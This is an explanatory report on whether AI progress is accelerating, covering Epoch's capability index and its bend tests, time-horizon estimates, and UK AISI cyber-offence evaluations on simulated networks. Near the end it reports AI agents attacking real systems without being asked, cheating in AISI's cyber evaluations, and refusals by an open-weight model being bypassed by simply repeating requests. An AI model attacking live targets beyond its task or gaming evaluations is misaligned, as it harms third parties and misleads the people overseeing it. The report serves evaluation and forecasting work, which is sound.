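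Safeguards on a company's own servers also protect people only for a limited period, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. AISI put the gap between the best proprietary models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and strip of safeguards, at four to eight months. If that gap applied to biology, open-weight models matched Claude Opus 4 between September 2025 and January 2026, before the trial of its usefulness to novices appeared.

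The UK is using some of this time to prepare. In autumn 2026 it set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

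## November 2025 to April 2026: statistical tests for a change of pace

A formal test for a change of pace needs several years of measurements on one scale. Biology tests saturate too soon to provide these, persuasion trials differ between rounds, and METR's time horizons cover a limited number of models. In November 2025, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, and Google DeepMind, which funded the work, proposed a way to build a longer series from existing benchmarks. Epoch used this method to test for a change of pace and concluded that AI progress had sped up in 2024.

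### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here, σ is the logistic function, the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR fits to its results. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of ability.

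The table shows two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 3.

| Model's ability | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the easier benchmark (D = 2.0) | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| Score on the harder benchmark (D = 3.5) | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 50% |

The two strongest models score almost the same on the easier benchmark, as do the two weakest on the harder one. But the scores of models tested on both benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other. Researchers can then place a model tested on only one benchmark on the same scale as the others.

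Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, adjusting all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until its predictions were as close as possible to the real scores. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does halving them all and doubling the slopes. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

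The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the version that Epoch AI keeps up to date. It gives each model a single score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and older scores can shift slightly when new results come in. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes, which makes their uncertainty easier to show. A score means nothing by itself, but Epoch maintains that a change in the slope of the trend in scores shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

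### Testing the alarm on simulated data

Nobody knows for certain whether or when real progress sped up, so Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated data. In a typical simulation, 600 imaginary models appear over ten years. Their abilities rise at a steady rate, with some random noise, until that rate doubles at the start of 2027. Benchmarks get harder at a constant rate throughout. Each model takes a quarter of the 30 benchmarks, and the researchers discard any score below 5% or above 95%.

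The detector uses only the remaining scores. It estimates the models' abilities and fits a line with one bend to those of the leading models, placing the bend at the date that gives the best fit. It raises an alarm if the line is sufficiently steeper after the bend than before it.

In one example the alarm came about three months after the rate doubled. With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the delay was usually two to three months. Noise affected the delay most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the speed-up mattered little, and the detector picked up a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

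The researchers also ran the detector on simulated data with no speed-up. It raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period.

If the pace doubles in 100 out of 1,000 periods and the detector catches 90 of those, a 38% false-alarm rate means it also raises 342 false alarms in the other 900 periods. Only 90 of the 432 alarms, or about one in five, would be real. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate in the study, fewer than half would be real.

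The false alarms also make the short delay less impressive, because a detector that often raises an alarm for no reason will sometimes, by luck, raise one soon after a real change. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce the false alarms but lengthen the delay. Ho and colleagues call their method "ad hoc" and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. Epoch AI's summary for general readers is less careful, because it calls the detection of a doubling within two to three months reliable and omits the false-alarm rate. It does acknowledge that real speed-ups may be gradual, whereas the simulated ones were sudden.

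### A faster trend from April 2024

On real scores, the detector placed the bend in April 2024. The leading models' ability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterward, or 1.95 times as fast. Ho and colleagues had set the alarm threshold at a doubling, so the result fell just short. When they included the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7. The estimated size of the speed-up is more useful than the yes-or-no result, because there is no important difference between a ratio of 1.95 and a ratio of 2.

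Epoch AI then examined the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a new record, tested 5,000 dates on which the trend's slope could have changed, and found that 8 April 2024 fitted best. Epoch reports a slope of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. It calls this a 90% acceleration, although the reported slopes give about 85%. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, they imply a doubling about every seven months before the change and every four months after it.

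A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more freedom to follow the data. Epoch therefore compared the two using standard measures that penalise extra freedom. The stricter measure favoured the bend by a factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence. Epoch then repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamplings of the data, and the bent line scored better in about 80% of them on the stricter measure and 90% on the other. In 90% of resamplings, the speed-up was between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold and the bend fell between March 2023 and August 2024. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence about when it sped up or by how much.

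Even this may overstate the evidence for a change of pace, because a search through 5,000 dates will often find one at which a steady but noisy trend seems to bend. Epoch's resampling shows how much the result depends on which models are in the data, but it does not show how often the search would find an equally convincing bend in a steady trend.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, searched its data for the date at which two separate lines most improved the fit over a single line. It then ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series with no bend. A bend in the real data counts as significant only if it is larger than those the search usually finds in the artificial series. One of the paper's measures passed this test. Applying the test to the ECI would give a false-alarm rate for Epoch's result.

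#### How soon could anyone have noticed?

Suppose the trend jumps from 8 points a year to 15. Three months later, a new record-setting model scores only 1.75 points more than the old trend predicts. The gap is 3.5 points after six months and 7 points after a year.

Those gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, scored 152.0, with an interval from about 149 to 157. If the speed-up had begun three months before its release, the old trend's predicted score would still have been well inside that interval. Even if analysts knew the old trend exactly, the gap would take just over five months to grow as large as the distance from 152.0 to the interval's lower end.

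More models would help, but a record-setting model appeared only about once every three months in Epoch's data. Different models' scores also share some errors, because a wrong estimate of one benchmark's difficulty affects every model that took it. A few months of real data would therefore rarely be enough to confirm that the pace had doubled, despite the short delays in the simulations. The analysis that found the April 2024 bend appeared more than a year and a half later, partly because nobody had built the index yet.

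### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which compared eight curves for each of four measures and did not assume a single bend. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several sets of mathematics problems, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks.

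| Curve | What it assumes about the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Global linear | The rate never changes |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models follow one straight line and other models another |
| Piecewise linear | The rate is constant or changes once |
| Log-augmented linear | The rate keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The rate rises as a power of the time elapsed |
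| Exponential | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | The rate rises without limit as a particular date approaches |

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later results, using a method called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with the scores of later models. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and made new predictions, repeating this to the end of the series. This method penalises a curve that fits past scores closely but predicts later ones badly. Epoch had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

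Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models matched the data best across the three. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, and their trend rose two to three times as fast as that of other models.

A jump in scores when the first reasoning models came out may explain why the earlier analysis put the bend in April 2024, five months before their release. That analysis required the trend lines before and after the bend to meet. If scores jumped three points in September and then rose 15 points a year instead of 8, the steeper line, extended backward, would meet the old one about five months earlier, in April.

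WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted the results best. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under such limits. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up might have been hard to detect.

Several curves with a steadily rising rate did almost as well as the reasoning split on individual measures, and Epoch says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. Constant and rising rates are hard to distinguish over short periods. If progress now runs at 15 points a year, the index will gain 7.5 points in the next six months at a constant rate, or about 8 if the rate grows by 30% a year. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in one model's score. Over two years, the gains would be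 30 points and about 39, so curves that are hard to tell apart today can imply very different dates for a dangerous capability.

Epoch also acknowledges that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers were using more computation to produce answers and were training models with more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Epoch cannot separate the effects of these changes with this data. The reasoning split also could not have served as an early warning, because nobody could fit a line through reasoning models until developers had released several.

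### A one-off jump or a lasting change?

A jump and a steeper slope affect lead time differently. Suppose a dangerous level is 30 points away and progress runs at 8 points a year, which leaves 45 months. A one-off jump of 6 points cuts this to 36 months. A lasting rise to 15 points a year cuts it to 24 months, and the reduction is larger for more distant levels.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, argues that reasoning was a single breakthrough whose benefits will run out. It models progress on METR's tasks as the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for the abilities of the underlying models and one for reasoning. It estimates that the first curve began to flatten just after o1-preview came out, and that the second would flatten in the near future. Capabilities would then level off unless there was another breakthrough of similar size.

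Later results do not show this yet. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Two years of steady progress is too long to be a brief jump, but it does not rule out a later plateau, because an S-shaped curve is almost straight around its midpoint. The index also shows no sign of a second speed-up after 2024, though noise could hide a mild one.

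Whether analysts notice a gradual speed-up also depends on what they compare the current pace with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends a baseline with fixed dates. If the rate of progress rises by 30% every year, comparing each year with the one before always gives a ratio of 1.3, and an alarm set at a doubling never goes off. Comparing with the original baseline gives a ratio of 2.2 after three years, which is enough to trigger it. Moving the baseline would also cause a problem after Epoch's single bend in 2024. An analyst who treats the faster trend since then as normal would not raise an alarm until the pace doubled again, to about 30 points a year.

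### Could the measurements create the bend?

The most fundamental objection to these findings is that ability, unlike time or distance, has no natural unit. Nobody can check whether going from 100 to 110 on the ECI is as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150. Epoch says the two should in theory be equally impressive, but this follows from the assumption that the same S-shaped function links ability to scores on every benchmark.

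Suppose the best scores in successive years are 118, 126, 141 and 156. The gains are 8, 15 and 15 points, so progress seems to have sped up. If each point above 126 were worth only 8/15 as much as a point below it, all three gains would be equal and the bend would disappear, but the models would stay in the same order. The bend that Epoch found would disappear if points above it were worth a little more than half as much as points below it.

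The data do not settle which function is right. Ho and colleagues found that a function made of straight lines, which rises evenly with ability from 0% to 100%, predicted scores about as well as the S-shaped one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* correctly argues that a benchmark can be useful for tracking the rate of progress even if it misses important parts of capability. But this does not answer this objection, because the measured rate depends on the size of the units just as the measured level does.

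Some evidence suggests that the scale is not the whole explanation. If points in a certain range were simply too easy to gain, every kind of model should pass through that range quickly. But OpenAI's reasoning models moved through the same part of the scale faster than its non-reasoning models. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 136 in September 2024 and o1 reached 142 three months later, while GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released in February 2025, scored only 137.

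The tests may still favour reasoning models. Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and more than half of the benchmarks came out after the April 2024 bend. If newer tests reward what reasoning models do well, those models' scores will rise faster than their general ability. The slope in the formula corrects for tests that separate models more sharply, but it cannot correct for a change in the kind of ability the tests measure.

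Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks. They compared results on benchmarks that leading developers had used to advertise their models with results on other benchmarks. Models appeared 0.12 units more able on the advertised ones, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. This is reassuring about deliberate optimisation, but it does not rule out a general shift in what researchers choose to test.

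Such a shift would also make the agreement between Epoch's measures weaker evidence. The mathematics index uses several of the same benchmarks as the ECI. METR's tasks are separate, but METR joined a set of very short tasks to sets of longer ones, and its series could bend where they meet. If two detectors each had a 38% false-alarm rate and made their errors independently, both would give a false alarm only about 14% of the time, but the second would add little if the same change in testing could trigger both. METR's series provides some separate support, since horizons kept growing quickly on tasks of several hours, which are much longer than those at the join.

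More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Suppose the best model inside a company improves by 12 points a year. If the company releases a model once a year, the public version is on average six months, or 6 points, behind the internal one. If it starts releasing one every two months, the average gap falls to 1 point. The public frontier therefore gains an extra 5 points during the switch, even though research has not sped up.

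To guard against distortion from changes in release schedules, Epoch repeated its April 2026 analysis on data prepared in four ways. One of them draws a line between successive record-setting models and takes a value from it for every day, so that a burst of releases does not count for more than a quiet period. The main conclusions held in all four. In any case, a change of schedule would produce a temporary gain and could not by itself keep the slope higher for two years.

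Anyone who doubts the scale can also track particular abilities. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends identifying milestones that matter and comparing samples of different models' output, instead of combining everything into one number. It also suggests looking at how much people use AI and what they would pay for it, though this evidence arrives later. Milestones have a clear advantage for safety because the date on which a model first completes a particular attack does not depend on any scale. But calculating a rate of progress from milestones requires more than one of them and a way to judge how far apart they are in capability. It is therefore better to use an index to notice a possible change of pace and milestones to decide what the change means.

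### Beyond coding and mathematics

Epoch warns that the acceleration it found may not extend beyond programming and mathematics. The three measures that showed faster progress draw mainly on these subjects, where answers are easy to check and which developers have targeted in training.

Faster growth in the ECI is therefore weak evidence about biology or persuasion. A model that writes better code could help someone who uses software to design a virus, but better coding does not show that novices have become better at growing cells, and it is even weaker evidence of how far a conversation moves a voter's opinion. The index can also miss the danger from a highly specialised model, which Epoch notes may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

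Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method puts each of these indices on the same scale as the general one, so if the mathematics index and the general index rise together, this does not show that mathematical ability is improving at the same rate as general ability. The indices can show that a model is better at mathematics than its general score suggests, but to tell whether one field is speeding up, readers have to look for a change within that field's own results.

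Doing this for a dangerous capability requires several years of results from many models on many tests of that capability. Cyber-offence comes closest to meeting that requirement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber ECI, using a modified version of the method. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack.

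## November 2025 to September 2026: the speed-up in cyber-offence

AISI and Lyptus Research have both applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking tasks, which measures the growth rate of cyber-offence directly rather than inferring it from coding or mathematics. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. By May two new models had far exceeded both trends, and AISI wrote that it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

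### How AISI measures cyber-offence

AISI tests models on its narrow cyber suite, a collection of self-contained tasks that each require finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. The tasks cover skills such as attacking web applications and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

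From each model's results, AISI estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to these task lengths for the models that were the most capable of their time. Every model gets at most 2.5 million tokens (the short chunks of text it reads and writes) per task, which limits how long it can work.

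### From eight months to 4.7

The February estimate covers the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, so it does not mean that progress almost doubled in speed over one winter. The earlier estimate of eight months was probably already too long for 2025 when AISI calculated it. If task length really had doubled every eight months from November 2024 to November 2025, the doubling time would have had to fall below two months over the winter to produce an average of 4.7 months for the 15 months to February 2026.

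The UK government announced the slower figure as a headline finding in December 2025, and AISI did not publish its faster February estimate until May 2026. Over those five months, a planner using the slower figure would have expected task length to grow about 1.5-fold, but at the faster pace it would have doubled.

AISI checked whether the new estimate depended on any single model by refitting the curve with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is reassuring because the curve is based on only a few models. But the check cannot detect an error that affects all of them. For example, if experts overestimated how long the hardest tasks take, every strong model's horizon would be too long, and growth would look too fast whichever model AISI left out.

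METR's data are a partial check on that kind of error, because METR used different tasks and timed different people. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons for software tasks since late 2024, or four months with Claude Mythos Preview included.

### Two models at the end of the scale

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon had grown at the February pace, the best horizon in April would have been about 40 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 was slightly behind the best models of its time, so the real trend line was somewhat higher, but still far below eight hours. The suite has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token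 limit.

Like METR, AISI therefore had too few tasks that the best models failed, and could put almost no upper bound on either model's horizon. If we treat the six tasks as a random sample of long hacking tasks, a model that could solve 60% of such tasks would solve all six about 5% of the time, so Mythos Preview is probably better than that. But a model that could solve 80% would solve all six about a quarter of the time, and one that could solve 99% would almost always do so. We can't tell from six successes whether Mythos Preview is closer to 80% or 99%, or how it would do on a task that takes a week.

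The exercises that AISI grades as expert level give a better idea of the size of the jump. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time at this level and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4%. That is a large improvement for one generation of models, though it looks less dramatic than the break in the time-horizon chart.

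### What the token limit hides

The limit keeps the comparison fair, since a newer model cannot get a longer time horizon just because testers spent more on it. AISI also needed the limit to calculate time horizons, because success rates were too high without it.

But an attacker can use more than 2.5 million tokens. Lyptus found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. AISI also reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so testing with a 2.5-million-token limit can understate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

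For example, suppose that under the token limit the best model's horizon grows 4.3-fold in a year, doubling every 5.7 months. Suppose also that five times as many tokens would have raised the older model's horizon 1.5-fold and would raise the newer model's 3.4-fold. With the larger budget, the horizon would then have grown almost tenfold over the year, doubling about every 3.7 months. The 1.5 is invented, but AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising such limits does change how fast the frontier appears to move.

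The same summer, AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the scores less certain, as it does for METR's.

### The Lyptus estimate

Lyptus Research, which Sean Peters describes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* as a non-profit based in Australia, grew out of his earlier work. In June 2025 he used five existing sets of hacking tasks to estimate that models' 50% horizon was doubling roughly every five months. The best models then had a 50% horizon of six minutes. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) acknowledged that this work had clear limitations, including that he gave models only one attempt at each task. The later Lyptus study involved ten professional security experts.

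| | AISI | Lyptus Research |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 months since 2024 |
| Required success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Token limit | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Human times | experts timed on over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest | ten professionals took part |

The choice of dates explains most of the difference between Lyptus's two figures. On its chart, the horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours in early 2026, which is 8.5 doublings in seven years, or one every ten months. If the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, it must have doubled about every 14 months before then, so the long-run average matches neither period's pace.

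The different date ranges may also explain part of the gap between Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months and AISI's 4.7. Lyptus's shorter window includes most of 2024, before reasoning models appeared, while AISI's window starts with the first reasoning models. The different success rates probably matter less, because in November AISI had found the same eight-month doubling time at 50% and 80% success. The tasks and the human completion times also differ, and nobody has separated their effects.

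Task length grows 4.3-fold a year on Lyptus's estimate and 5.9-fold on AISI's. The gap between them matters less than it seems, because both are well above the 2.8-fold growth implied by the official figure of December 2025. Neither estimate includes Mythos Preview or anything later.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Short exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion requires an attacker to chain many steps. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to take over. *The Last Ones* imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and ends with the theft of data from a protected database. AISI thinks an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as grouped into nine milestones. *Cooling Tower* simulates an attack on an industrial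 control system, with seven steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A harder range, *Zero Energy*, came later in 2026.

| Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
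| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The improvement was big, but counting only completed runs makes it look more sudden than it was. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

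The two versions of Mythos Preview were checkpoints, copies saved at different points in the model's development. The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two models that each complete 45% of runs on average would differ by at least three completions in ten runs about a quarter of the time. But the later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not. AISI concluded that a model can improve noticeably without a new release. A rule that requires testing only when a company launches a new model would miss such a change.

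The early ranges were easy targets in that they had no active defenders, lacked common security tools, and did not penalise a model for setting off an alarm. AISI said success on them showed that a model could attack small, weakly defended networks once an attacker had gained access. AISI could not say how Mythos Preview would do against well-defended networks.

### GPT-6 Astra

The next large improvement came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges involving real, current software and devices. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the tests. The challenges had no planted weaknesses, so a model sometimes had to find one that nobody knew about. Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34.

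| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Exercises in avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels are predictions and do not seem very accurate. Sol did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "easy" ones, and Astra did better on "hard" than on "medium". The table is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a challenge each model can solve. The improvement between the models is much clearer, because both took the same tests. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and in part of a common web browser, though the browser attack worked only because the testers had turned off one of the browser's protections.

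Astra was far better than Sol at breaking in but no better at avoiding detection (last row), which matters for defended networks. A single growth rate for cyber-offence can therefore hide skills that are hardly improving. Irregular also reports that Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

### The hardened range

Zero Energy is a cybersecurity test that simulates a company doing sensitive research. AISI made it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and security experts spent five months designing, building and securing it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, and AISI did not plant any route to the goal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2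 Astra had. Both succeeded in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

AISI told the models only what they had to achieve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. The fastest took five hours and 18 minutes.

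Both Astra models have a completion rate of 100%, so that measure can't show further improvement, but time and cost can still show changes in the pace of progress. GPT-6 Astra's typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while its successor's took a little over a third of the time and cost about 40% as much. Repeating the test with later models would show whether time and cost keep falling.

The test was easier than AISI intended. A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The network's computers had automated protection, but no security team was watching the network, and AISI had to turn off one Windows protection that did not work in the simulation. AISI also tested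 the models without their usual safeguards against misuse. But it thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could make the models more effective.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the test network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British business networks by themselves.

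The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the progress an acceleration and sees no sign of it slowing. The evidence for rapid progress since April is strong. Before then, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones, and a model released five months later solved a much harder range. But passes on two tests of different difficulty aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and AISI's latest estimate is still its February figure of 4.7 months.

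CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and that progress still exceeded them. These repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecasters were underestimating the pace of progress, not just unlucky with one test.

### How long open-weight models lag behind

In cyber-offence, the adaptation buffer that Toner describes lasts until an open-weight model matches the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts this delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months falls within AISI's newer range.

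AISI compared each open-weight model with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On the range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of seven months. AISI considers the range evidence weaker because it has so few ranges. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks five months after that model's release, but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

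The shorter lag gives defenders less time, but it doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight developers are catching up in capability. If task length was doubling every eight months in 2025, the old lag of six to ten months was 0.75 to 1.25 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, the newer lag of four to seven months is 0.85 to 1.5 doublings. On these figures, open-weight developers are no closer in capability, and the lag in months shrank because everyone sped up. But if task length was already doubling every 4.7 months throughout 2025, the old lag was 1.3 to 2.1 doublings, and open-weight developers have gained ground.

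If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match the original Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. However, AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight developers could reproduce that spring's large jumps. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, trailed the best closed American models. Haigh cites a lag of four to six months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Astra was released in September, so that lag would put their arrival between January and March 2027.

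Restricted access had provided even less time before a comparable closed model became available. Willison (2026) pointed out that by 30 April, GPT-5.5 was generally available and AISI had found it comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only three weeks earlier. However, OpenAI can monitor GPT-5.5's users, block requests and withdraw the model, which nobody can do reliably once people have downloaded a model's parameters. When V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI simply repeated the requests a few times.

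Price is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimates that a full attempt at a range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus, a closed model. This partly makes up for V4-Pro's lower success rate, provided that failed attempts do not alert the target.

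### Are real attacks speeding up?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic said the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, people made a few key decisions, and the attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. Some of the login details Claude reported obtaining did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

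The campaign took place around September 2025, when AISI put the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's newest model at 16 minutes. Attackers could divide a 20-hour intrusion into smaller tasks and let people handle the failures, so they evidently did not have to wait for a model that could complete it unaided. A short time horizon is therefore poor evidence that a model is harmless.

In 2026 AI agents also attacked real systems without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. These incidents show that the agents' skills carry over from simulations to at least some live targets. By December, the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department had all recently suffered AI-assisted attacks, according to the Jakarta Post.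 "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a better-written email to an autonomous intrusion, so a list of such attacks does not show how much AI contributed or whether its contribution is growing.

General figures on cybercrime measure the speed of attacks but not its cause. CISO Community's *The striking collapse of the handoff window* (2026) summarises the annual report of Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins. In 2022, a group that had broken into a network typically took more than eight hours to pass its access to a second group. In 2025 it took 22 seconds. Mandiant also found that attackers now typically exploit a flaw about seven days before a fix is available. The handover became faster because criminal groups specialise and work together directly. The figures also predate Mythos Preview. Attacks were already getting faster for reasons that need not involve AI, which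 will make AI's effect harder to isolate.

Studies of people indicate more directly who could carry out attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that both beginners and fairly technical users failed harder hacking exercises when they had the chatbots of 2025. RAND concludes that anyone who can install one of the publicly available agents of 2026 could complete many of those exercises. Like AISI's early ranges, the exercises had no defenders, and RAND notes that tests of this kind leave out how AI could help the defending side.

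That contribution could be large. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. Defenders who own the software can give a model that code, which attackers often can't do. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix is installed, and the NCSC now advises organisations to install fixes within hours rather than days.

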